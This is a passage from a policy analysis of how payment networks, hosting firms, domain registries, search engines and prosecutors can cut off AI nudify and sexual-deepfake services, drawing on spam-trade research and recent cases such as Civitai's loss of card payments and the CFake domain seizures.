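There are fewer operators than websites. ISD's evidence for this includes at least 12 groups of sites with identical icon files and five matches between contact email addresses. Ten domains also shared one network address at Vercel, but this is weak evidence of common ownership because hosting companies often put unrelated customers behind the same address. ISD suggests that operators keep several sites partly in case they lose one. A registrar that cancels a single domain therefore disrupts an operator much less than a supplier that identifies the operator and drops all its sites.

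ISD was able to identify 14 companies, with registrations as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It found none registered in a single country with transparent ownership and governance. The company behind one of the busiest sites had registrations in England and Belize, including one at a home address in Norwich, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. It also used one legal entity to collect customers' money and another to provide the service, so a claimant might win a case against one and find that the other holds the assets.

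The payment findings need the most care. A Visa or PayPal logo does not prove that a site has a merchant account. The owner may have added it to look trustworthy, and ISD's software also counted mentions of company names in a page's text. Square's first place is especially doubtful, since an image generator's page might well use the word "square" to describe the shape of a picture. ISD did not verify that the sites could accept these payment methods, and found no evidence that the payment companies knew of any such use.

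On some of the 28 sites, the "pay by card" button led to an intermediary that charged the card and paid the site in cryptocurrency. The checkout looks normal to the customer, but the card company may have no direct relationship with the nudify service. Other sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with over a million monthly visitors took 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to collect payments through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut. It advertised earnings of $1,000–$5,000 a month for this work.

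ISD made no purchases because it did not want to give money to the operators. That was reasonable, but it meant ISD lacked the kind of evidence that had mattered most in the spam study. McCoy (2016) explains that investigators need a test purchase to trace a merchant account, which is why rogue payment processors try to block such purchases. Without test purchases, ISD could not tell whether three intermediaries or thirty handled most of the card payments. A regulator or card network could find out by buying credits on each site without ever uploading a photograph. The cost would be small, since the spam researchers paid no sales organisation more than $277.

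Even a complete map of these businesses would leave out people who make the images themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes forum communities that rely on model-hosting sites, file-sharing services and software for combining AI tools. ISD found guides on the forum 4chan for running such models on a home computer. Users who follow these guides don't pay a nudify service, and they no longer depend on a supplier once they have downloaded the model.

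### What it costs to lose a supplier

Levchenko and colleagues measured the damage from losing a supplier as the cost of replacing it plus the revenue lost in the meantime. Some suppliers also keep money that belongs to the offender, so a fuller formula is:

cost of losing a supplier = replacement price + (daily revenue × days offline) + funds forfeited

The last term can be large for a bank account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that payment providers commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A merchant who loses the account may lose all of this money, which in many cases could exceed $1 million.

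Suppose an illegal service earns $10,000 a day, all of it by card. A new domain costs $10 and takes an hour to set up, and a new merchant account costs $5,000 to open. If sales are steady and the bank holds back 10% of them for 90 days, it holds 10% × $10,000 × 90, or $90,000, of the service's money at any time. The table gives a low and a high estimate for the bank account.

| Supplier lost | Replacement price | Revenue lost | Funds forfeited | Total |
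|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name, replaced in an hour | $10 | $417 | $0 | $427 |
| Bank account, replaced in 5 days, with a 90-day holdback | $5,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | $145,000 |
| Bank account, replaced in 14 days, with a 180-day holdback | $5,000 | $140,000 | $180,000 | $325,000 |

Even on the low estimate, the authorities would have to take down about 340 domains to cost the owner as much as closing one bank account would. The formula somewhat overstates the loss of revenue, because the owner saves commissions on the lost sales and some customers will come back later. But more than half of each bank total is forfeited money, so the comparison does not depend on the exact number of lost sales.

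The domain estimate fits spammers better than nudify services, because a spammer can put a new link in the next batch of emails. More than half the visits to ISD's ten busiest sites were direct, which usually means people typed or had saved the address, and another quarter came from search engines. If a nudify service lost half its revenue for a week while customers looked for its new address, the total cost would be about $35,000. That is still a quarter of the low estimate for a bank account, and an operator with a well-known second site would lose less.

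Offenders can protect their payments in the same way. McCoy and colleagues found that some illegal pharmacies kept accounts at several banks. If the service in the example split its sales equally between two accounts, and the second could take over immediately, losing the first would cost the service about $50,000 with a 90-day holdback.

The bank estimates may not apply to a site that receives its card payments in cryptocurrency. If the intermediary passes the money on immediately and the site can find another intermediary within a day, the site loses only about $10,000 plus any joining fee. ISD did not measure the delay in replacing an intermediary or the holdback. Until someone measures both, the case for treating payments as the best chokepoint for nudify services rests mainly on evidence from the spam trade.

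An offender may also struggle to replace a supplier that holds the only copy of its data. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site for deepfake pornography, after a critical service provider withdrew and the site lost data. A new server is cheap but of little use to a site that has no copy of its files. Investigators should therefore find out what each supplier holds for the offender, as well as what it charges.

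### What makes a good chokepoint

A supplier's large market share matters only when the service cannot operate without the supply and few other firms are willing to provide it. Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing tracking code, was on 51% of the sites ISD studied, but a nudify service can run without it. Two certificate issuers covered 88% of the sites, but a site that lost its certificate could apply to another issuer.

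Cutting off a supplier also works only if the offender takes longer to replace it than investigators take to identify the replacement. Levchenko and colleagues thought investigators could identify a seller's new bank with a few test purchases faster than the seller could open another account. Offenders can usually replace domain names faster than investigators can find the new ones. The offender must also need the supply repeatedly, so this approach does not work for an AI model that someone has already downloaded.

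A supplier can act only if it can recognise the offender. In the spam study, 85% of pharmacy purchases carried the correct card-network code for drug stores, so most of the banks had a good idea of what their customers sold. A card company that sees only a payment to a cryptocurrency intermediary knows much less. When someone pays a nudify bot with Telegram Stars, Apple or Google handles the purchase of the Stars, but Telegram is better placed to see which bot receives them.

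The supplier must also be vulnerable to legal action, or to pressure from a company that is. A bank in Azerbaijan could largely ignore an American court, and Levchenko and colleagues doubted that the sales were even illegal in some of the banks' home countries. But the bank needed Visa's network to reach Western customers, and Visa could fine or expel it. When a supplier is out of legal reach, investigators should check who supplies it. Cloudflare, Namecheap and Google are American companies, so US courts can reach them directly, although that alone does not oblige them to drop a customer.

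Finally, the action should do little harm to legitimate customers. Closing one merchant account affects one business, while blocking a shared network address can take legitimate websites offline. Requiring certificate issuers to verify every applicant would burden a huge number of ordinary site owners to inconvenience a few hundred illegal services.

The table applies these tests to nudify services. The entries are judgements, and those for card accounts rely heavily on the spam study.

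| Supply | Few willing suppliers | Slow to replace | Supplier can recognise the offender | Law can reach the supplier | Little harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | No | No | Yes, if it checks the site | Often | Yes, if it cancels one name |
| Protection from attack | Partly | Probably not | Yes, if it checks the site | Yes, for Cloudflare | Yes, if it drops one customer |
| Security certificate | No | No | Hardly | Yes, for the main issuers | No, if every applicant needs checking |
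| Merchant account at a bank | Yes, in the spam trade | Yes | Usually, unless the merchant disguises its business | Often through the card networks | Yes, if it closes one account |
| Card-to-cryptocurrency intermediary | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Depends on the country | Yes, if it drops one merchant |
| Telegram Stars | Yes, only Telegram runs them | No, if the service accepts other payments | Yes | With difficulty; Apple and Google are easier to reach | Yes, if it removes one bot |

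Advanced AI chips come from fewer suppliers than most things in the table, but restricting them would do little to stop a nudify service, which needs little computing power. If a nudify site has a merchant account, that account is the best target. For a site that takes cryptocurrency instead, investigators first need to learn how many intermediaries will serve it and how quickly it can switch between them.

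## Cutting off payments

A card payment from a customer to a shop requires at least three other companies. Each of them follows the card network's rules and can lose money by breaking them, which gives investigators a way to act against a seller they can't identify.

### How a card payment works

Suppose someone pays $20 for credits on an illegal AI service. The customer enters the number of a card from their bank, called the issuing bank. The service passes the number and the price to its acquiring bank, which sends a request through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks whether the customer has the money and whether the sale looks suspicious. The issuing bank can see the acquiring bank, the country and a code for the merchant's line of business. If it approves the sale, it sets the $20 aside, and the money typically moves to the acquiring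 bank within about a day.

Cardholders can dispute a charge months after a purchase, and if the merchant has vanished by then, the acquiring bank pays. Acquiring banks therefore charge merchants more in trades with many disputes or legal problems. McCoy and colleagues put the fee at under 2% of sales for some ordinary shops and at 10% or more for a high-risk merchant. CCBill, a processor that works with adult sites, charged as much as 14.5%, according to Fortune (2021).

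Many merchants use a payment processor, which signs them up, checks them and handles their transactions on behalf of an acquiring bank. This suits small businesses, but a dishonest processor can run several sellers' transactions through one account, or through accounts in the names of shell companies. The bank may then never learn what the customers bought.

A complaint usually starts with an investigator's test purchase, which reveals the acquiring bank, as it did in the spam study. The investigator can also give the evidence to the card network, which then looks up the bank. The network tells the acquiring bank to deal with the merchant. If the bank does nothing, the network can fine it, raise the fine for each further violation and eventually stop it from opening merchant accounts. When the bank closes the account, the merchant has to find another bank and may lose the revenue the first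 one held back.

### What happened after complaints

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, including by requiring banks to have $100 million in equity capital to sign new contracts with high-risk online merchants. The White House's intellectual-property coordinator had also helped trademark owners and payment companies agree on a faster complaint process. When trademark owners began using it heavily in late 2011, McCoy and colleagues were already making test purchases from the sellers.

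The researchers followed 40 affiliate programmes, the sales organisations behind spam and similar advertising. Of these, 25 sold medicines and 15 sold counterfeit software. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases an account disappeared within 30 days.

To see how well sellers recovered, the researchers checked what happened when they next ordered from the same programme after each account went out of use. Of these accounts, 48 had drawn complaints and 185 had not.

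| Next purchase from the programme | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Succeeded through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made programmes change banks. After a complaint, the next purchase went through the same bank in 5 of 48 cases (about 10%), compared with 67 of 185 (36%) for accounts with no complaint. But complaints did much less to stop sales altogether. No later purchase succeeded in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% of cases without one. The difference came entirely from counterfeit software, where the figure after a complaint was 38%.

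That 38% is only six of 16 accounts. A failed purchase also doesn't prove that a seller has lost its bank, since some sellers had learned to refuse test buyers. A Latvian bank that software sellers used was also caught up in an unrelated banking crisis in November 2011, just as the complaints began. The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. One programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum reported that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed.

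### Why persistence made the difference

A large software manufacturer pursued every programme that sold counterfeit software and complained again whenever one of them found a new account. Complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and the medicine trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable than the trade in counterfeit software.

A bank that accepts a risky merchant is betting that the fees will exceed the fines. If a seller with $10,000 a day in card sales pays the bank 10% and the account lasts a year, the bank collects $365,000 and can absorb a fine of, say, $50,000. If the account lasts only a month, the bank collects $30,000, and the same fine would exceed its fees. McCoy and colleagues argue that even specialists in high-risk merchants had no interest in a client whose every new account would soon attract a complaint. Occasional complaints raise a seller's costs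 but still leave the next bank a reasonable chance of profit.

Surviving sellers tried to stop investigators from completing a purchase. Fourteen pharmacy programmes held orders until they had confirmed them by telephone. Others asked for scans of a driving licence or a prescription, blocked cards from particular banks, or sold only to existing customers. These defences reduced their sales. After one programme began to require photo identification, an advertiser complained that customers were completing only about 10% of orders. A nudify service that asked for a passport would probably lose many customers too.

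Sellers also took advantage of the complaint rules. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programmes selling counterfeit software dropped the complaining company's products, continued selling counterfeits of other brands and kept their accounts. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. Other sellers lied to their banks about what they sold. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct business code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out, whoever reports them, so these disguises tend not to last.

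The software campaign is good evidence that complaints about payments can cripple an illegal trade, but the manufacturer behind it had money, lawyers and a commercial reason to keep complaining for months. Someone whose photograph has been put through a nudify service usually has none of these, so a regulator, police unit or charity would have to keep making the test purchases for them.

### Civitai after the card companies left

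Payment companies have already forced changes at Civitai, a large AI business. Its site lets people share image-generating models, including small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person or style. It also sells a currency called Buzz, which users spend on generating images. Civitai operates openly and has venture-capital backing, but people used models from the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

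Civitai (2025) says payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose its ability to take payments. In April, the site banned several kinds of sexual content and made images of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The card processor was not satisfied and stopped service without warning a day before the planned date of 23 May, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

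Civitai then banned every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. In *Policy Update* (2025), it said the ban was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. As 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes, Civitai also cited new regulations in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure was probably not the only cause.

The loss of card payments hurt Civitai. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53%, even though the company tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. These figures don't measure revenue, and some buyers may have left because of the new content rules. In October Civitai relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site without sexual content that accepted cards through Stripe. In April 2026 the company moved its mature content to another address, civitai.red,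 according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says on its sales page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

The models themselves were much harder to get rid of. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before deleting their files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that pressure from payment processors led Tensor.Art to restrict pornographic and celebrity models in July as well.

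In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. A large batch of them appeared on CivArchive, an archive of models from other sites, on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. At the time of the study, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through CivArchive.

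New uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This does not prove that the ban on real people failed, because the ban came only in the last ten days of May. The count also includes sexual content that Civitai's rules allowed, and only 935 models in the whole sample imitated real people.

Some users found the banned models harder to get. *It Takes a Forum* quotes a 4chan user who wrote in July 2025 that people had been forced to make private replacements and that models of two celebrities were still missing. The paper also records a brief rise in discussion of models and other tools on 4chan that July and August, which may reflect displacement from Civitai. Its data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't show how much discussion there was before it.

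Payment pressure changed what a company was willing to host, but it couldn't remove files that people had already copied. It may work better against those who make such models for money, because a maker who takes commissions needs a way to collect each payment. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 linked models, mainly of pornography and copyrighted characters, whose makers advertised 914 completed commissions. Other developers sold models or images through ordinary payment sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi.

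### Making payment firms look at their customers

In August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 US states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple and Google about sexual deepfakes. According to their national association, NAAG, they asked the companies to explain how they identify and withdraw payment authorisation from sellers of deepfake tools and content, and to commit to doing more. Mastercard told Payments Dive, a trade publication, that it investigates specific instances of unlawful activity that it sees or hears of. A list of nudify sites and their acquiring banks, compiled from test purchases, would give Mastercard such instances to investigate.

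The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can go further and sue. Its recent cases concern tech-support scams, in which fraudsters persuade people to pay for repairs their computers don't need. Restoro-Reimage, an offshore operation, paid $26 million in 2024 to settle FTC charges. The agency then pursued the companies that had handled Restoro-Reimage's card payments. Paddle, a European processor, agreed to pay $5 million, stop serving certain tech-support sellers, and screen its clients (FTC, 2025).

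In September 2026 Nuvei, a Canadian processor, agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle FTC allegations that it had processed more than $30 million for Reimage between 2017 and 2023, partly through its own acquiring bank in Cyprus. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) adds that Nuvei's underwriters had allegedly flagged the scam as "very bad". Nuvei replied that the settlement covered five former merchant accounts and less than 0.011% of its transaction volume, Payments Dive reported.

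Whether a $4.85 million settlement deters a processor depends on how much the processor earned. If Nuvei had charged Reimage 10%, it would have collected about $3 million in fees and lost money on that client after paying the settlement. But a processor that put its chance of getting caught below about 60% would still expect to profit. That threshold would be lower if serving such clients was expensive, and higher once fees from the other merchants in the case are included. The screening duties may matter more than the payment because they also affect future clients.

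Ferguson and Meador explain that the FTC goes after payment processors because civil lawsuits do little to deter scammers thousands of miles away. But they now require the agency to show that a processor knew of the unlawful conduct, should have known, or deliberately avoided finding out. They argue that processors liable for every fraud by a client would refuse all but the best-established merchants.

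Nudify services would be harder to catch with the usual warning signs. Victims of a tech-support scam often dispute the charge, and a high rate of disputes alerts the payment processor. A nudify customer gets the image they paid for and has little reason to dispute the charge, and the person harmed by the image has no part in the payment. Ferguson and Meador say that a low dispute rate does not excuse a processor that should have learned of unlawful conduct in another way. Looking at the merchant's website would often be enough to discover it. It is less certain that the FTC could use its power over unfair practices here, because that power concerns injury to consumers and the victim has bought nothing.

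### Cryptocurrency as a way out

A seller who loses card payments can ask for cryptocurrency, which needs no acquiring bank. Counterfeit-software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin in 2012, but sources on all sides told McCoy and colleagues that this had not worked. Far more people own cryptocurrency now, but Civitai still lost more than half its buyers after losing card payments, and some of those who stayed used gift cards.

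A nudify service could survive losing half its customers if its running costs were low. If sales fell from $10,000 to $4,700 a day, a drop like Civitai's, a service that cost $2,000 a day to run would still make $2,700, but one that cost $5,000 would close.

A site that is cut off from card payments can also use an intermediary that charges the customer's card and pays the site in cryptocurrency, but the intermediary needs its own merchant account. A test purchase would reveal the intermediary's acquiring bank, and the card network could tell that bank to make the intermediary drop its illegal clients. One such demand might affect many sites.

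Sellers who take cryptocurrency directly usually need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money, and many countries require exchanges to check their customers' identities. Some sellers accept stablecoins, tokens that are meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze tokens held at a particular address, which nobody can do with Bitcoin. In both cases investigators first have to find the seller's address, which takes repeated test purchases if the site creates a new address for each sale.

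Exchanges can also reopen under new names. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange, in 2022, but it kept trading until March 2025, when American and European authorities seized its website and Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze funds held there. People behind Garantex then set up a successor, Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned in August 2025. Authorities therefore need to be as persistent with exchanges as with banks.

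### When lawful customers lose their accounts

Payment companies can also cut off people who have broken no law. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that served merchants it suspected of fraud. Critics said it led banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses, such as payday lenders and gun dealers, and the department ended it in 2017. Ferguson and Meador's knowledge requirement reduces this danger, because a processor that makes honest checks no longer has to fear a lawsuit over every bad client.

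Disputes over adult content continue. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* that the site, where artists collect money from fans, acted even against years-old posts and named payment processors as the cause. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly banned art about humanlike animals after processors classed some of it as simulated bestiality.

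Enforcement can also be inconsistent. According to 404 Media, Stripe had processed payments for Civitai despite Stripe's ban on adult content. Yet it dropped WishTender, a gift-list site that is friendly to sex workers and allows no nudity. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, told 404 Media that such refusals push sex workers onto services that take a much larger share of their income.

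Natasha Tusikov makes a more general objection in *Chokepoints* (2017), a study of how governments use private companies to police the internet. She argues that officials press payment and internet firms into informal enforcement agreements with little democratic or judicial oversight. The complaint procedure that trademark owners used in 2011 fits this description. It came out of White House negotiations rather than a statute, and it worked quickly partly because nobody had to go to court.

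Published criteria would answer part of the objection. A rule against services that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent would cover nudify sites and leave most adult art alone. The processors' demand that Civitai remove all sexual content was far broader. But sellers can work around narrow rules, as the pharmacies did with generic drugs, so someone has to revise those rules as the trade changes.

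Giving a merchant notice and a chance to appeal would protect businesses from being cut off by mistake, but it would also give offenders time to prepare. Civitai's users copied thousands of models during the notice period. A bank can limit this risk by suspending new sales and keeping the revenue it has held back while the merchant responds. An honest merchant would get its account and money back, although even a week without sales can hurt a small business.

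Requiring a court order gives the strongest protection but takes the longest, and by the time a judge has ruled on one account, the seller may be using another. A reasonable compromise would let a bank suspend an account immediately on the evidence of a test purchase, with a prompt independent review. It would require a court order when a government wants to cut off a business whose legality is disputed. This would restrain officials, but a card network could still refuse lawful customers for commercial reasons unless legislators also gave those customers a right to an explanation and an appeal.

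## Hosting, domain names, search and app stores

A site that shows sexual deepfakes for free and earns its money from advertising has no merchant account for a bank to close. But like a nudify service, it has to stay online and be easy to find, and it depends on technical companies for both. These companies mostly serve honest customers, and any of them can stop serving the site.

### What each company does

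When someone types a site's address into a browser, the browser looks up the name in the domain name system, which returns the numerical address of a machine. A registry keeps the master list of names with a particular ending (the American company Verisign does this for .com), and registrars sell those names to the public. If the site uses a content-delivery network such as Cloudflare's, the numerical address belongs to the network, which fetches pages from the host that stores the files. A certificate lets the browser verify that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection.

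New visitors usually find the site through a search engine, an advertisement or an app store. Many sites let visitors log in with a Google or Apple account so they don't need another password.

The recovery times in the table are estimates for an operator with ordinary technical skill and no warning.

| Company | What the site loses if the company withdraws | Likely recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Server host | Everything, until the files are on another server | Hours to a few days with a backup; perhaps never without one |
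| Content-delivery network | Speed, protection from attack, and concealment of the server host | About a day if nobody attacks the site; weeks if somebody does |
| Registrar | The domain name, if the registrar suspends it | About an hour to buy a new name; longer to win back visitors |
| Registry | The domain name, whichever registrar sold it | The same, but moving the old name to another registrar doesn't help |
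| Certificate issuer | The encrypted connection; browsers warn visitors away | Minutes, through another issuer |
| Search engine | People who don't already know the address | Days to months, until a new address ranks well |
| App store | New downloads; copies already on phones may keep working | Days to weeks, under a new developer account |
| Advertising company | Customers if the site buys ads, income if it sells space for them | Hours to days, under a new account |
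| Sign-in service | One-click login | Less than a day, by switching to email and password |

MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025, according to Ding and colleagues. Its operators blamed lost data and the withdrawal of a service provider. They did not name the provider, so it is unclear whether it was the site's host. The closure also followed an investigation by three news organisations, so the operators may have had other reasons not to rebuild.

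Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment, recovered after losing its content-delivery network, Cloudflare. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes how the activist Clara Sorrenti campaigned for Cloudflare to drop the forum. Without Cloudflare's protection, hostile traffic could make the forum almost unreachable. Cloudflare at first refused, then dropped it in September 2022. Kiwi Farms suffered weeks of interruptions, but it changed hosts, built its own filter against attacks and is still online.

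Nudify services have also survived pressure from platforms, courts and regulators. In its July 2025 review of 85 sites, Indicator found that some had closed after such action, but called the trade as a whole "remarkably resilient". Three months later, the main domain of Clothoff, one of the best-known services, received 1.98 million visits, which Indicator put at more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Clothoff's traffic may have grown because rivals closed, but it kept its domain despite attracting more public attention than almost any of them.

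### The suppliers of 88 deepfake sites

Morgan, Farid and Nightingale (2026) traced the companies behind sites that publish AI-made sexual images of real people in *The Backbone of Abuse*. Between 5 February and 19 March 2026, they examined 400 web addresses collected through keyword searches and Google Alerts. Only 88 hosted such images, and 38 of those were dedicated to them. Many of the others were gambling, travel or cooking sites that used the keywords to rank higher in search results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026).

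The researchers then ran each site through web-analysis tools. The table shows the leading supplier in each layer for the 38 dedicated sites, with counts from Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Most rows give the number of matches between sites and companies, so one site can be counted several times in the same row.

| Layer | Leading supplier | Count |
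|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 matches |
| Content delivery | Cloudflare | 34 of 54 matches |
| Domain name system | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 matches |
| Certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 matches |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 matches |
| Content-management software | WordPress | 24 of 27 matches |

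The hosting figure probably overstates how many files Cloudflare stores, because an outside tool usually can't identify the server behind the company's network. The sample also leans towards celebrities, because the researchers needed recognisable faces to judge whether an image was fake. Sites that target classmates or former partners may use different suppliers.

All five dominant companies forbid illegal use of their services. Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not reply when Cole asked about the findings. Google said it could not investigate without the domain names, which is fair, although the researchers had found most of the sites through Google's own search engine. Morgan proposes that charities and governments verify the sites' addresses and share them with the companies, so that each company does not have to find the sites itself.

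WordPress objected to its place on the list. WordPress.org distributes free software that anyone can install on any server, and it told Cole that it has no access to the sites that use it. Farid replied that a related business, WordPress.com, does host sites, and that its delivery network and its Jetpack add-on can serve images for sites hosted elsewhere. Both accounts can be true, because WordPress is the name of both a program and a hosting business. The 24 matches show only that a site uses the program, and nobody can take back a copy of free software. An investigator would have to check which of the 24 also use the hosting or image services, which the supplier could withdraw.

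Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* says that most complaints concern sites for which the company only passes traffic along, and that its response depends on the service involved. When another company stores the files, Cloudflare usually forwards the complaint. The Anti-Defamation League, an American civil-rights group, disputes this defence, pointing out that Cloudflare's network, traffic analytics and protection from attack together keep a site accessible even if the files are elsewhere. Spamhaus compiles lists of abusive internet addresses that email and network companies use to block traffic. Its *Too big to care?* (2024) adds that criminals use Cloudflare to mask what they are doing.

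Whether a company counts as a "host" matters less than what it can do about a complaint. Cloudflare can't delete a picture from someone else's server, but it can stop serving the site and can identify the server behind its network. Forwarding a complaint to the host works if the host is honest, but not if it exists to ignore complaints.

### How a domain seizure works

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, in what prosecutors called the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that Italian cyber police had alerted US authorities to CFake. Homeland Security Investigations, a federal police agency, examined the material and in February interviewed a woman who said that images of her were forged and had caused her psychological harm. The harm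 she described mattered because the Act requires that the publisher intended or caused harm.

An investigator then set out the evidence in a sworn statement, and the government obtained warrants. The Act allows the state to take property used to commit the offence, in this case the domain names. With a warrant, the authorities can require the registry or registrar to change the entry for a name so that visitors reach a police notice. This works without the site owner's cooperation, even if the police do not know who the owner is.

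Seizing a domain name leaves the site's files in place. An owner with a backup can put the same pictures online under a new name within hours, for about $10. French police also arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June and accused him of helping to run CFake. Investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. Detaining a suspected administrator should do more to keep the site offline than seizing its domain name, unless someone else has the files and wants to run it.

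The Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced a larger seizure on 14 September. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reports that the 12 sites carried sexual images of about 1,200 people. Bragg relied on a 2023 New York law and said his office could act against any site accessible from Manhattan. But in practice, a New York warrant is far more useful against a .com name, whose registry is American, than against one ending in .ru.

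Bragg would not say whether arrests would follow, but he promised to watch for attempts to revive the sites on new domains (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). His office did not release the sites' names, so it is difficult for anyone else to check whether they have returned.

The best evidence about the aftermath of seizures comes from *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), which searched 160 domains in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. It linked the names of 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. Bragg's seizures removed the exposure of 19 members on eight domains, which benefits them even if copies soon appear. But more than a month after the authorities seized another prolific domain, probably one of the two taken in June, Google still returned 47 records from it. A search result can show a person's name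 beside the title of a pornographic page long after the page has gone. Prosecutors could ask search engines to clear these records on the day of a seizure.

It is harder to establish whether MrDeepFakes users moved elsewhere after the site closed. Ding and colleagues report that many members of a deepfake forum on Reddit went to MrDeepFakes after Reddit banned the forum in 2018. Shultz cites a finding that daily activity on a 4chan board where people commissioned deepfakes almost tripled between 2025 and 2026. MrDeepFakes had closed before that growth, so some of it may have come from the site's former users, but better and cheaper image generators would also have increased demand.

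Registries can also act in bulk. Freenom gave away domain names under five country endings, including .tk, and spammers and fraudsters registered huge numbers of them. Freenom stopped after a lawsuit. In Spamhaus' *Trends, policy and cheap TLDs*, the security specialist Dave Piscitello says the number of blocklisted names under country endings then fell dramatically. Many of the offenders moved to other cheap endings and others opened accounts with free web hosts, so the change raised their costs only a little.

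### Search engines, advertising and sign-in

Morgan and colleagues found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites within the first two pages of Google results, 20 of them on the first page. A casual user might not find them as easily, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. As Novaknown notes, their searches ranged from words in a site's name to its full address.

ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app", terms that a newcomer might try. Each search engine returned at least one result leading to such a tool in its first 20, and on Bing it was the first result for all three terms. Ding and colleagues describe another test, in which the independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. Almost every search for a name with the word "deepfake"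 returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page.

Google says it demotes sites with many successful removal requests and promotes non-explicit pages where it can. Demotion relies on victims finding the pages and complaining. In 2025, 47 attorneys general asked Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to go further by showing users warnings and steering them away from tools for making deepfakes.

Removal from search could cost a nudify service up to about a quarter of its revenue. About a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites on ISD's map came from search engines. If those visitors spend as much as others, a service earning $10,000 a day would lose $2,500 a day. After 58 days the loss would reach $145,000, the low estimate for the cost of closing its bank account. These losses are upper limits, because some people would use another search engine or hear of the service elsewhere. The calculation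 also assumes the search engine keeps removing new addresses as the operator creates them.

Nudify services also attract customers through advertising and paid referrals. Ding and colleagues cite a study by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, of 34 services that together attracted over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The services advertised on large social networks and paid existing users to post referral links. ISD found that suspected automated ads used the names of popular tools that had closed to attract people still searching for them.

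Sites that publish deepfakes are more likely to sell advertising space than to buy it. Google prohibits earning advertising money from non-consensual sexual content, yet it accounted for half of the advertising matches on the 38 dedicated sites. Blocking the ads would reduce the owner's income, even if the owner is anonymous, without taking anything offline.

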